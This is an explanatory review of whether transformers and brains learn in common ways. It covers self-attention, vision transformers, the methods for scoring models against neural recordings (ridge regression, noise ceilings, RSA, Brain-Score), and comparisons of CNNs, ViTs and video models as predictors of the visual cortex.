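# Do transformers and brains learn in common ways? Evidence from neural prediction, grid and place cells, and controlled rearing

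## The claim that transformers and brains learn alike

A transformer is a kind of artificial neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for translating text. It now underlies ChatGPT and most other AI systems, including many that handle images, speech and video. Its designers did not model it on the brain, but over the past several years neuroscientists and computer scientists have reported a series of resemblances between the two. Some now argue that transformers acquire their abilities in much the way brains do.

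Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) conclude in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds* that "brains and transformers learn in common ways". They trained small transformers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. They ask whether engineers have created an "alien" form of intelligence that works by its own principles, or whether transformers share key computational principles with brains and so approximate biological learning. Later in 2026, Pandey, Wood and colleagues made a narrower case, about edges alone, in *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves*.

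The January paper also draws on earlier studies, two of which concern mechanism. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, designed a circuit of neurons and astrocytes (star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses) whose output approximates a transformer's. Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski (2024), in *Transformers and Cortical Waves*, suggested that travelling waves of activity keep a trace of the recent past available across the cortex, much as a transformer has a whole sentence available at once. Two more studies compare internal activity. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, used the features of artificial networks to predict activity in the visual cortex of humans and macaques. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*,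 found units in a modified transformer that behave like the brain's navigation cells. The last two studies are the Indiana University group's own. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, compared transformers with newborn chicks given the same views of a single object. A 2024 follow-up, *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, examined both failures and successes.

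Some of these citations provide weaker support than the list suggests. Kozachkov and colleagues and Muller and colleagues hypothesize about how brain tissue might do what a transformer does, but neither group observed a brain doing it. Conwell and colleagues wrote mainly about language models, and the pure-vision model that best predicted human visual cortex in their study was not a transformer. Whittington and colleagues reported grid, band and place cells, but the 2026 paper also credits them with reporting border and direction cells.

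### Four readings

"Learn in common ways" can mean at least four things.

The claim that transformers and brains learn alike can mean that they have *shared representations*, so the same inputs produce similar internal patterns of activity in both. To test this, researchers show a brain and a model the same images or sentences, then measure how well the model's features predict the brain recordings, or whether both systems treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. They can also look for single units in the model that respond like known types of neurons.

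To claim *shared computations* is to claim that both systems perform the same operation on their inputs, whatever they are made of. A mathematical proof that some circuit could perform the operation is a start, but the claim also needs recordings or interventions that show a real circuit behaving as the mathematics predicts. Whittington and colleagues base their case on a mathematical relationship between their transformer and an existing model of the hippocampus, and they say explicitly that they do not base it on the matching cells. Their argument therefore depends on how good that model of the hippocampus is.

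*Shared learning outcomes* means that the same experience produces the same abilities and failures. Evidence has to come from studies that control experience, because otherwise a difference in ability could reflect a difference in data. Failures are especially informative because many quite different systems can succeed at the same task.

The claim could also mean that transformers and brains share a *learning rule*, the procedure by which experience changes the strength of each connection. Evidence for a shared rule would have to show how connections change, either through measurements of synapses during learning or through experiments that block a signal the rule requires and look for the predicted deficit. None of the six cited papers reports such measurements or experiments.

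### Self-attention

The operation at the heart of a transformer is self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Three learned matrices then turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these vectors as the rows of Q, K and V gives the formula

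Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for each query are positive and sum to one.

For the three tokens "the cat slept", the query for "slept" might be (2, 0, 0, 2), so d = 4. These numbers are invented; in a real model, training determines them.

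| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The output for "slept" is the weighted average of the values, about (3.3, 9.1), and most of it comes from "cat". Without the division by √4, the weight on "cat" would be 0.87 rather than 0.67. With long vectors, the dot products can grow so large that one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves very small gradients for training, so they scaled the dot products down.

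A transformer runs several self-attention operations in parallel (eight "heads" in the original model), passes each token through a small feed-forward network, and repeats this over many layers. Self-attention by itself ignores order, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the output for each one. The model therefore adds a position encoding, a vector that marks each token's position.

The model computes the attention weights in the table afresh for every input, but the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values change only during training. Finding something like attention in the brain would therefore be evidence about how the brain computes. It would not show how the brain acquired its version of the matrices.

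### Images and inductive bias

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied this design to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. An image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size the Indiana group used, yields 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 192 numbers. The same learned matrix converts each list into a token vector, and the model adds a position encoding. Self-attention can then link any patch to any other from the first layer on.

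A convolutional network (CNN), the older standard for images, instead slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every location. Each unit in an early layer receives input from only a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine neighbourhoods into larger regions. When an object shifts to the left, the response to it also shifts to the left. These properties are the network's inductive bias, meaning what its design favours before it processes any data.

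A strong bias helps when data are scarce. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on mid-sized datasets such as ImageNet (1.3 million images) scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, the ViTs matched or outperformed the best CNNs.

Inductive bias affects what a resemblance between a network and the brain can prove. Pandey and colleagues point out that even untrained CNNs contain units tuned to oriented edges, as the visual cortex does, so finding such units in a trained CNN reveals little about learning. A ViT is a cleaner test, but it still has some built-in assumptions about images, because it groups neighbouring pixels into patches and applies the same matrix to every patch. It is therefore not quite the blank slate that they describe. These assumptions may matter little, since *An Image is Worth More Than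 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes transformers that take single pixels as tokens and still perform well.

### Training and testing a network

Training adjusts the numbers in a network's matrices, its weights. The network processes an example, a loss function scores the error as a single number L, and gradient descent moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

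where η sets the size of the step. Consider a network with one weight, w = 2, whose output is w times its input. For an input of 3 and a target of 9, the output is 6. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals 4.5, and its slope with respect to w is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. A step size of 0.01 raises w to 2.09 and the output to 6.27, a little closer to 9.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights. Backpropagation makes the calculation practical by finding the slope for every weight in one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Researchers dispute whether brains could do anything similar, partly because, as *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) notes, the method requires matching forward and backward connections.

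In supervised learning, the target is a label that a person supplied, such as "dog". In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the data. For example, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and a video model can reconstruct patches that the researchers hid. The Indiana group's main model, ViT-CoT, takes three successive frames spanning 300 milliseconds and learns to give them similar vectors, while pushing apart the vectors of frames from other moments. It groups successive frames because things seen in quick succession are usually the same thing. The researchers chose this objective because extensive evidence suggests that animals also exploit this regularity, so they built the similarity in objective into the model. An objective specifies what to improve but not the learning rule, which determines how each connection should change.

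A self-supervised network has no output that names objects, so researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what it has learned. They freeze the network, attach a single layer that computes weighted sums of its features, and train only that layer on labelled examples. In a 2023 study, Pandey and colleagues trained probes to tell two objects apart from 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested them on a twelfth. A high score shows that the information is present in a form a single layer can use, but not that the network used it for anything. The probe is also trained with labels, which a chick does not get.

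### The brain regions in question

Most of the comparisons involve two parts of the brain. The first is the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that supports object recognition. Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. Neurons there respond to edges at particular orientations within a small part of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. From V1 the stream runs forward to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), on the lower side of the brain. Receptive fields get larger along the stream, and many IT neurons respond to shapes and whole objects. Studies of people often measure the neighbouring occipitotemporal cortex instead, including the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to object shape.

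The second is the hippocampus together with the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of its input. The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe and supports memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in one or a few spots. The entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many spots laid out in a triangular lattice.

### Why one likeness does not establish another

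We cannot infer from a match between a model's internal activity and the brain's that the two do the same thing in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this inference fails even in simple networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps. In these networks, an input x produces the hidden activity h = W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. But the hidden activity becomes Mh, and unless M merely rotates or reflects it, the pattern of similarities between inputs can change too. Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. Different readout weights can also produce different outputs from the same hidden activity.

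This freedom has limits, because a network that must keep working when noise disturbs its weights needs representations that reflect the task. Biological synapses are noisy, so a match between brain and model may still be informative about pressures that both face. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that similar representations are sufficient for similar function. It seems to disagree with Braun and colleagues largely because it defines function differently. It counts two representations as functionally similar if the information in them is equally usable for a task, whereas their theorem concerns what a network with a particular readout does. A related problem arises in nonlinear networks, where models that standard similarity measures cannot distinguish may differ in their internal organisation, according to *Decoding Alignment without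 Encoding Alignment* (2026).

Similar representations do not require similar experience either. Conwell and colleagues gave text-only language models the captions of photographs and used the models' features to predict how neurons in macaque IT responded to the photographs themselves. Although the monkeys had no language, the language models' average score was 0.338, compared with 0.441 for vision models that received the images. The researchers attribute the overlap to the structure of the visual world, which written descriptions also reflect.

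Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained one CNN design with four learning rules, backpropagation and three meant to be closer to biology, then compared each version with brain scans of three people. Accuracy on a ten-way image test ranged from 39% to 75%, but in the lateral occipital complex no two versions differed reliably in their similarity to the brain. This is weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable, because every score there was tiny and below the level of agreement between the three people. But it shows that we can't always identify a network's learning rule from its brain-similarity score.

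A shared computation would not show that transformers and brains learn alike either. The circuit that Kozachkov and colleagues designed can carry out self-attention with whatever query, key and value matrices it has, and a brain might arrive at those matrices by backpropagation or by some other process.

Learning outcomes come closest to the ordinary sense of "learning alike", but they too are not enough to identify the learning rule. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports that when the Indiana group reared its models on line drawings, the ViTs, like chicks, failed to learn object recognition, while the CNNs succeeded. Both kinds of network had the same temporal objective and learned by gradient descent, so the difference in outcome came from the architecture. With the learning rule held constant, a match with chicks on this test is evidence about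 what a ViT's design and objective jointly produce.

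## How a model is scored against recorded brain activity

Studies of shared representations usually report neural predictivity, a measure of how well a model's features predict recorded brain activity. Researchers call the features plus the fitted map to the brain an encoding model. Two studies can get different scores from the same network and the same brain because the score depends on several decisions about how to measure it.

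### From stimulus to prediction

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) used recordings from two macaques that looked at 2,560 greyscale images for a tenth of a second each. Each image showed one of 64 objects, such as a particular face or car, at a random size, angle and position against a natural background. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4, an intermediate stage of the ventral stream. The monkeys saw each image about 50 times. Averaging the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared gave one number per image for each site.

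The model then receives the same images. Researchers choose one layer and record the output of every unit in it, so that each image becomes a list of features. For each recording site, they look for a weighted sum of the features that reproduces the site's responses:

ŷ = Xw

Here X has a row for each image and a column for each feature, and w holds the weights. The procedure is a linear probe with brain responses in place of labels, repeated for every site. A typical fMRI dataset has about 100,000 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes fitting a separate model to each voxel.

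When there are more features than images, some set of weights will reproduce almost any responses, noise included. Ridge regression, the most common remedy, penalises large weights. It picks the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single feature, the solution is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose the feature equals −1, 0 and 1 for three images and the responses are −2, 0 and 2. Ordinary regression (λ = 0) gives a weight of 2, and λ = 2 shrinks it to 1. Researchers typically try about 20 values of λ and keep the one that works best on training images they have set aside. Schrimpf and colleagues used a different method, partial least squares. They first compressed each layer's features to the 1,000 combinations that varied most across images, then fitted the responses with 25 components.

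The fitted weights then predict responses to images left out of the fit, and the usual score is the Pearson correlation r between predicted and recorded responses. Some studies instead report R², which is also lowered by predictions of the wrong size. Predictions with the right pattern but half the right size have an r of 1 and an R² of 0.75. Because ridge regression shrinks predictions, the λ that gives the best r may not give the best R².

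### Correcting for noise

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. This variation is noise, and the true differences between responses to different images are the signal. If the noise on a single showing has nine times the variance of the signal, averaging 16 showings cuts the noise variance to 9/16 of the signal variance. The reliability of the average, which is the share of its variance that is signal, is then 1 / (1 + 9/16) = 0.64.

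A perfect model would correlate with this average at √0.64 = 0.8, which is the noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) derives the general formula, the square root of signal variance over total variance. The formula takes the square root because the recorded average contains noise and the perfect model's prediction does not. Two separate averages of 16 showings would correlate at 0.64, since both contain noise.

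A model with a raw correlation of 0.48 reaches 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 of the ceiling. It explains 0.48² = 0.23 of the total variance, and since only 0.8² = 0.64 is explainable, that is 36% of the explainable variance. Both figures are legitimate, but they are easy to mix up. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) uses the squared version and would report 0.36. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts fMRI responses to films, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and calls it 54% of the explainable variance, although squaring 0.54 gives about 29%.

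Nobody knows the signal variance in advance, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated showings. One way is to split the showings into two halves, average each half and correlate the two averages. Each average uses only half the data, so it is less reliable than the full average. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), corrects for this, where r is the correlation between the halves. In the example, averages of eight showings would correlate at 0.47, and the formula recovers the full average's reliability of 0.64.

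These estimates can be wrong. In *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models*, predictions exceeded their estimated ceiling for 176 of 1,012 combinations of person and task, and 42% of those cases came from the five people with the least reliable data. The formula also accounts only for noise in the test data. It assumes unlimited training data, so even the right model would fall short of the ceiling if it were fitted to a few hundred images.

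Other studies set the ceiling by testing how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), the best models matched or beat this ceiling in almost every visual region. This ceiling measures how similar people's brain activity is, so a model can pass it and still leave predictable activity unexplained.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

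Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain and a model without fitting a map between them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, picture each stimulus as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, voxel or model unit. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records the distance between every pair of points. A popular distance is one minus the correlation between the two activity patterns, so identical patterns are 0 apart and unrelated ones 1 apart. With invented numbers, the RDM of a brain region for four pictures might be:

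| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bus | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric, so it holds only six distinct comparisons. Suppose a model's distances are 0.3 for cat and dog, 0.7 for cat and car, 0.9 for cat and bus, 0.8 for dog and car, 0.6 for dog and bus, and 0.4 for car and bus. Ranked from smallest to largest, the pairs come in the same order as in the brain, except that cat–car and dog–car are swapped. The rank correlation between the two RDMs, which is the RSA score, is 0.94. With 100 pictures, there would be 4,950 pairs.

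A linear fit can select the features that predict brain activity, whereas standard RSA uses every feature without reweighting. Suppose a model has one unit that separates animals from vehicles, as this brain region does, and a hundred units that track background colour. Regression can put all its weight on the one useful unit and predict well, but the model's RDM will mostly reflect background colour. Similarly, with enough data a linear fit can undo the matrix M that Braun and colleagues used to rearrange a network's hidden activity, but M still changes the RDM. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes RSA as in some sense the stricter measure and finds that a good linear fit does not guarantee a good RSA score.

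RSA is also lenient because an RDM pools the whole population and doesn't record what each neuron does. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* found that even random subsets of neurons scored close to the maximum when compared with the full population.

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports both standard RSA and a hybrid that first fits a linear map from the model to the brain, then compares the RDM of the predictions with the brain's own. The fitting step restores some of the flexibility that RSA was meant to remove.

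### What the recordings measure

"Brain activity" can mean the spikes of one cell or the blood supply of a patch of tissue.

| Method | What it detects | Spatial detail | Time detail | Usual subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectrodes | Spikes from one neuron or several near the tip | Single cells or small clusters | Milliseconds | Monkeys, mice |
| Intracranial electrodes | Combined electrical activity of the tissue around each contact | Millimetres | Milliseconds | Epilepsy patients |
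| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | About 2 mm | Seconds | Healthy volunteers |
| EEG and MEG | Voltages on the scalp, or magnetic fields just outside it | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Healthy volunteers |

Microelectrodes come closest to recording the brain's equivalent of a model's units, but many "single-neuron" datasets do not isolate single neurons. The THINGS ventral stream dataset contains the responses of two macaques to 22,248 images. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes it as single-neuron electrophysiology, but the electrodes recorded multi-unit activity, the pooled spiking of neighbouring cells. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a median ceiling in IT of 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other, so the same raw correlation would be a different fraction of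 the ceiling in each animal.

The number of electrodes also affects the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) corrected for small samples of neurons when comparing CNNs with the visual cortex. The networks resembled V1 more than IT, but the resemblance between animals also dropped from V1 to IT, by a similar factor. Relative to the resemblance between animals, the networks were about equally close to both areas.

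An fMRI voxel pools the activity of roughly 100,000 neurons or more, and its signal lags that activity by several seconds. When the stimulus is a film or story, researchers handle the lag by including several copies of the features in the regression, each shifted by a different delay. The regression weights the copies separately for each voxel, so researchers don't need to assume that blood flow responds at the same speed throughout the brain.

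EEG and MEG can follow a response as it unfolds, but the signal is weak and blurred by the time it leaves the head. Repeating the stimulus helps. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) draws on EEG recordings with 80 showings of each test image, but stories are harder to repeat so often. *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (2025) fitted ridge models to recordings of people listening to stories. The average r was 0.07 over the temporal lobe for one person's MEG and 0.27 over the top quarter of locations for another person's fMRI. The gap probably reflects noise more than the features, so raw correlations from different methods are not directly comparable.

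Intracranial electrodes avoid much of the blurring. Surgeons implant them to find the source of a patient's seizures, so their placement depends on medical need. Coverage is patchy and differs from patient to patient.

### Brain-Score

Schrimpf and colleagues also turned their procedure into a public platform where anyone can submit a model. Their original composite score was the unweighted average of predictivity for V4, predictivity for IT, and a behavioural score. For the behavioural score, 1,472 people saw images for a tenth of a second each and chose which of two objects each image had contained. A model scores well if the images that are hard for people are also hard for it, so a model that never made a mistake would not get full marks.

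MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page describes a platform that now covers language as well as vision and draws on dozens of datasets. Each benchmark combines a dataset, a metric and a ceiling, and a score of 1 means that the model matches the data to ceiling level. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) required every vision model to take images as input, attempt the same tasks as the subjects, and commit to which layer stands for which brain region, so that modellers can't choose a different layer for each dataset.

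The neural benchmarks score a model's internal features, so they can rank models whose outputs are identical. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) adjusted a trained image network's weights while holding its outputs fixed. One network's score on a Brain-Score-style measure rose from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images, and such shifts were as large as those from switching architectures.

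The overall average can also hide disagreement among the benchmarks. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) found an average correlation of only 0.198 across 69 of the platform's metrics, so a model's rank on one metric poorly predicts its rank on another.

### Choices that move the score

A network with 48 layers has 48 chances at a high score, and reporting the best of them biases the result upward. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) notes that this could make large models look more brain-like just because they have more layers. As a check, it chose each model's layer using four-fifths of the participants and scored that layer on the rest. With RSA, the size of a layer can also matter. In Leutenegger's untrained CNN, a late layer with 512 units was the most similar to V1, scoring 0.10, while the first layer, the usual counterpart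 of V1, scored 0.05.

Studies also differ in how many features they give the regression. Schrimpf and colleagues kept 1,000, Höfling and colleagues kept 5,919, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used 50. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks whose features vary along more independent dimensions tend to predict held-out responses better, in both monkeys and people. The raw number of units seems to matter less. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, reduced every layer to 1,000 components and found that the original feature count did not consistently predict neural scores. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026)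 applies a stricter test, in which the regression can use only a handful of model units for each neuron. A model then needs units that resemble the neuron, because the regression can't combine thousands of units to approximate it.

The strength of the penalty, λ, matters because some recording sites are noisier than others. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* chooses λ separately for each voxel or electrode, which allows a heavier penalty where the data are poor.

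The choice of stimuli can make a model's success misleading. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched short silent film clips. Labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity even in early visual areas, because particular objects in natural films tend to appear with particular shapes and movements. When the researchers fitted the labels together with motion features, using a separate penalty for each set, the labels predicted activity only in areas selective for categories such as faces and bodies.

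The score also depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Höfling and colleagues trained on 1,000 clips that each person saw three times and tested on 102 clips that each person saw ten times. The extra repeats make the test responses less noisy and raise the raw scores. In continuous recordings, neighbouring moments resemble each other, so a random split can put near-copies of the test data in the training set, which has inflated some results for language models. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) guards against this by holding out whole scanning runs.

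A model's score also depends on how much data is used to train the regression, and this effect varies between models. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) derives the expected error of a ridge regression from the size of its training set, how the variance of the model's features is distributed across dimensions, and how well those dimensions align with the neural responses. Different combinations of variance distribution and alignment can produce the same error, so two models can get the same score for different reasons.

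## Vision transformers as predictors of the adult visual cortex

Early comparisons between artificial networks and the visual cortex almost all used CNNs. ViTs let researchers test whether a network needs local, repeated filters to predict brain activity. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2021) scored 72 networks against fMRI recordings from 16 regions of the human visual system. Transformers, which do not use convolution, predicted the recordings about as well as CNNs did.

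Networks from public libraries usually differ in design, training task and training images, so two networks can predict the brain equally well because the effects of these differences cancel out. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) set out to separate the three factors in a much larger comparison, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, published in *Nature Communications*. In *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) found that CNNs and ViTs predicted the human ventral stream about equally well when training conditions matched. The training objective and the training images both mattered more than the architecture. Höfling and colleagues identify the variety of the images as the most consistent influence.

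The 2024 study used only fMRI and scored each network by its best layer for each brain region. Two networks can get the same score even if their brain-like features appear at different depths or at different points in training. More recent studies have looked at both the depth and the timing.

### Size, training and images in one family of transformers

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) followed one design through training, using eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised ViT from Meta. Five versions ranged from 21 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from 1.7 billion photographs, mostly from Instagram and other websites. The other three had 300 million parameters each and learned from 10 million images of one kind, either everyday photographs, satellite pictures or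 microscope images of cells.

Eight adults had each viewed about 10,000 scenes in a high-field fMRI scanner for the Natural Scenes Dataset, and four other adults had viewed 22,500 images during MEG. Raugel and colleagues used these brain recordings to compute three scores. The encoding score is the usual correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The spatial score measures whether deeper layers best predict regions farther from V1, and the temporal score measures whether deeper layers best predict later activity.

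For the largest model, the encoding score averaged 0.09 across fMRI voxels, up from 0.03 before training, and reached 0.45 in the best voxel. These are raw correlations, not corrected for noise. The spatial score was 0.38, and the temporal score was 0.96 according to the main text but 0.84 according to a figure caption. The spatial and temporal scores were both negative before training, because the deepest layers best predicted the earliest and simplest responses. The network therefore acquired the brain's ordering through training, since stacking layers was not enough to produce it.

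The encoding score rose only slightly with model size, from 0.096 for the smallest model to 0.107 for one fifty times larger, with 1.1 billion parameters. Most of the gain was in higher-level areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. Training on everyday photographs, satellite images or images of cells improved the scores, which suggests that the three kinds of image share some visual structure. Everyday photographs gave the best results, even in V1.

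The study's most striking result concerns timing. For each brain region, Raugel and colleagues found the "half-time", the point in training at which the encoding score reached half its final value. Averaged over the brain, this came after about 2% of training, or 800 million images. V1 and V2 came first and prefrontal regions last, and a region's half-time correlated at 0.91 with its distance from V1. Half-times also tracked four properties of the cortex:

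| Property of the region | Correlation with half-time |
|---|---|
| Growth in surface area between infancy and adulthood | 0.88 |
| Thickness of the cortex | 0.77 |
| Slowness of the region's own activity | 0.71 |
| Amount of myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals | −0.85 |

Regions that mature slowly tend to be thick, slow and lightly myelinated, so Raugel and colleagues suggest that the network's training may model part of the brain's development.

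The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because they rest on at most 15 regions. The four properties also tend to change together between sensory and association cortex, so they are not four independent tests, and distance from V1 alone predicts the half-times at least as well as any of them. Every recording came from an adult, so the study shows when the model comes to resemble each mature region but has no data on when a child's brain reaches that state. A simpler explanation may be that complex features have to build on simple ones, in which case any layered network might learn them in this order. The study could not test this because it included only DINOv3, which the paper lists as a limitation.

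Other transformers show a similar ordering by depth. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used RSA to compare 37 pretrained vision and language transformers with the Natural Scenes recordings. On average, the vision models' shallow layers best matched early visual cortex, and their deepest layers best matched lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which responds to people, animals and movement. Regions that respond to the layout of scenes matched a broad range of layers.

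Some networks may not fit the average. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) found that the layers of networks with the same architecture could match the visual areas in very different ways if their objectives or training data differed, despite similar overall brain scores. The layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, followed the order of the visual areas. Models trained to classify images or to outline the objects in them did not follow it consistently. This makes it hard to attribute the ordering to self-attention.

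### Video models

V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised video transformers also from Meta, has the highest scores in recent comparisons. The model learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks on fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. V-JEPA 2 came first across the visual cortex as a whole, on both linear predictivity and RSA. Höfling and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues reached a consistent result in 2025 and linked high predictivity across many areas to the objective of predicting how a scene will change.

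V-JEPA 2 led by a small margin. The other leading models included a ViT trained on 3D structure and two versions of CLIP, one of which was a CNN. Höfling and colleagues called a model "effectively equivalent" to the leader if its average score fell within the leader's 95% confidence interval, and in most regions several models qualified.

V-JEPA 2 also had an advantage in this comparison that was unrelated to self-attention. It processed each clip whole, whereas the image models processed one frame at a time and the researchers averaged the results, which discards most information about motion. Comparing it with a CNN trained on the same videos with the same objective would show how much the architecture contributes, but the 47 networks did not include such a CNN, and all of the video models were transformers.

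Some evidence suggests that training a network to predict can produce a good match to visual cortex without a transformer. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) cropped a series of glimpses from each photograph along a realistic path of eye movements and trained a network to predict the features of the next glimpse. Their best version was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and a frozen CNN supplied the features of each glimpse. On 515 scenes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, this network matched high-level ventral cortex better than any of the many leading vision and vision-language models they tested. The second-best model was a CNN.

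That margin is probably somewhat inflated. Thorat and colleagues reported each network's best match over all its layers. For the glimpse networks, they also selected the best position in the sequence, which gave those networks more chances at a high score. But the recurrent network also beat networks with the same design that learned to name the objects in a scene or to predict the meaning of its caption, and their best matches were selected from the same range of layers and glimpses. The training objective therefore seems to have made a difference.

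### CNNs and transformers layer by layer

fMRI is too slow to show when a network's features match the brain's response. Baghel and colleagues used EEG recordings of ten people to compare six CNNs with two ViTs. They fitted each network's features to the responses to 16,540 images, then predicted responses to 200 others, which each person had seen 80 times. The score was the highest correlation between predicted and recorded responses at any moment in the recording, averaged over 17 electrodes at the back of the head.

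With a ViT, researchers also have to choose which tokens to use in the regression. Both ViTs had one token per image patch and a "CLS" token, which gathers information about the whole image. A regression can use the CLS token alone, the average of the patch tokens, or every patch token separately.

| Network | Tokens used | Best single layer | All layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (CNN) | n/a | 0.654 | 0.677 |
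| ResNet-50 (CNN) | n/a | 0.653 | 0.670 |
| CLIP, CNN version | n/a | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| DINOv2 (ViT) | CLS and every patch | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| CLIP, ViT version | CLS and every patch | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| DINOv2 (ViT) | CLS only | 0.448 | 0.477 |
| CLIP, ViT version | CLS only | 0.448 | 0.476 |

The choice of tokens mattered far more than the choice of architecture. Averaging the patches was hardly better than using the CLS token alone (0.505 for DINOv2 and 0.478 for CLIP, with all layers together), probably because averaging discards where things are in the image. The gap between CNNs and transformers nearly disappears when every patch is included, but with only CLS tokens, CNNs would have seemed much better models of the brain. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, had the highest overall score, but the spread across the eight networks was smaller than the standard error on each.

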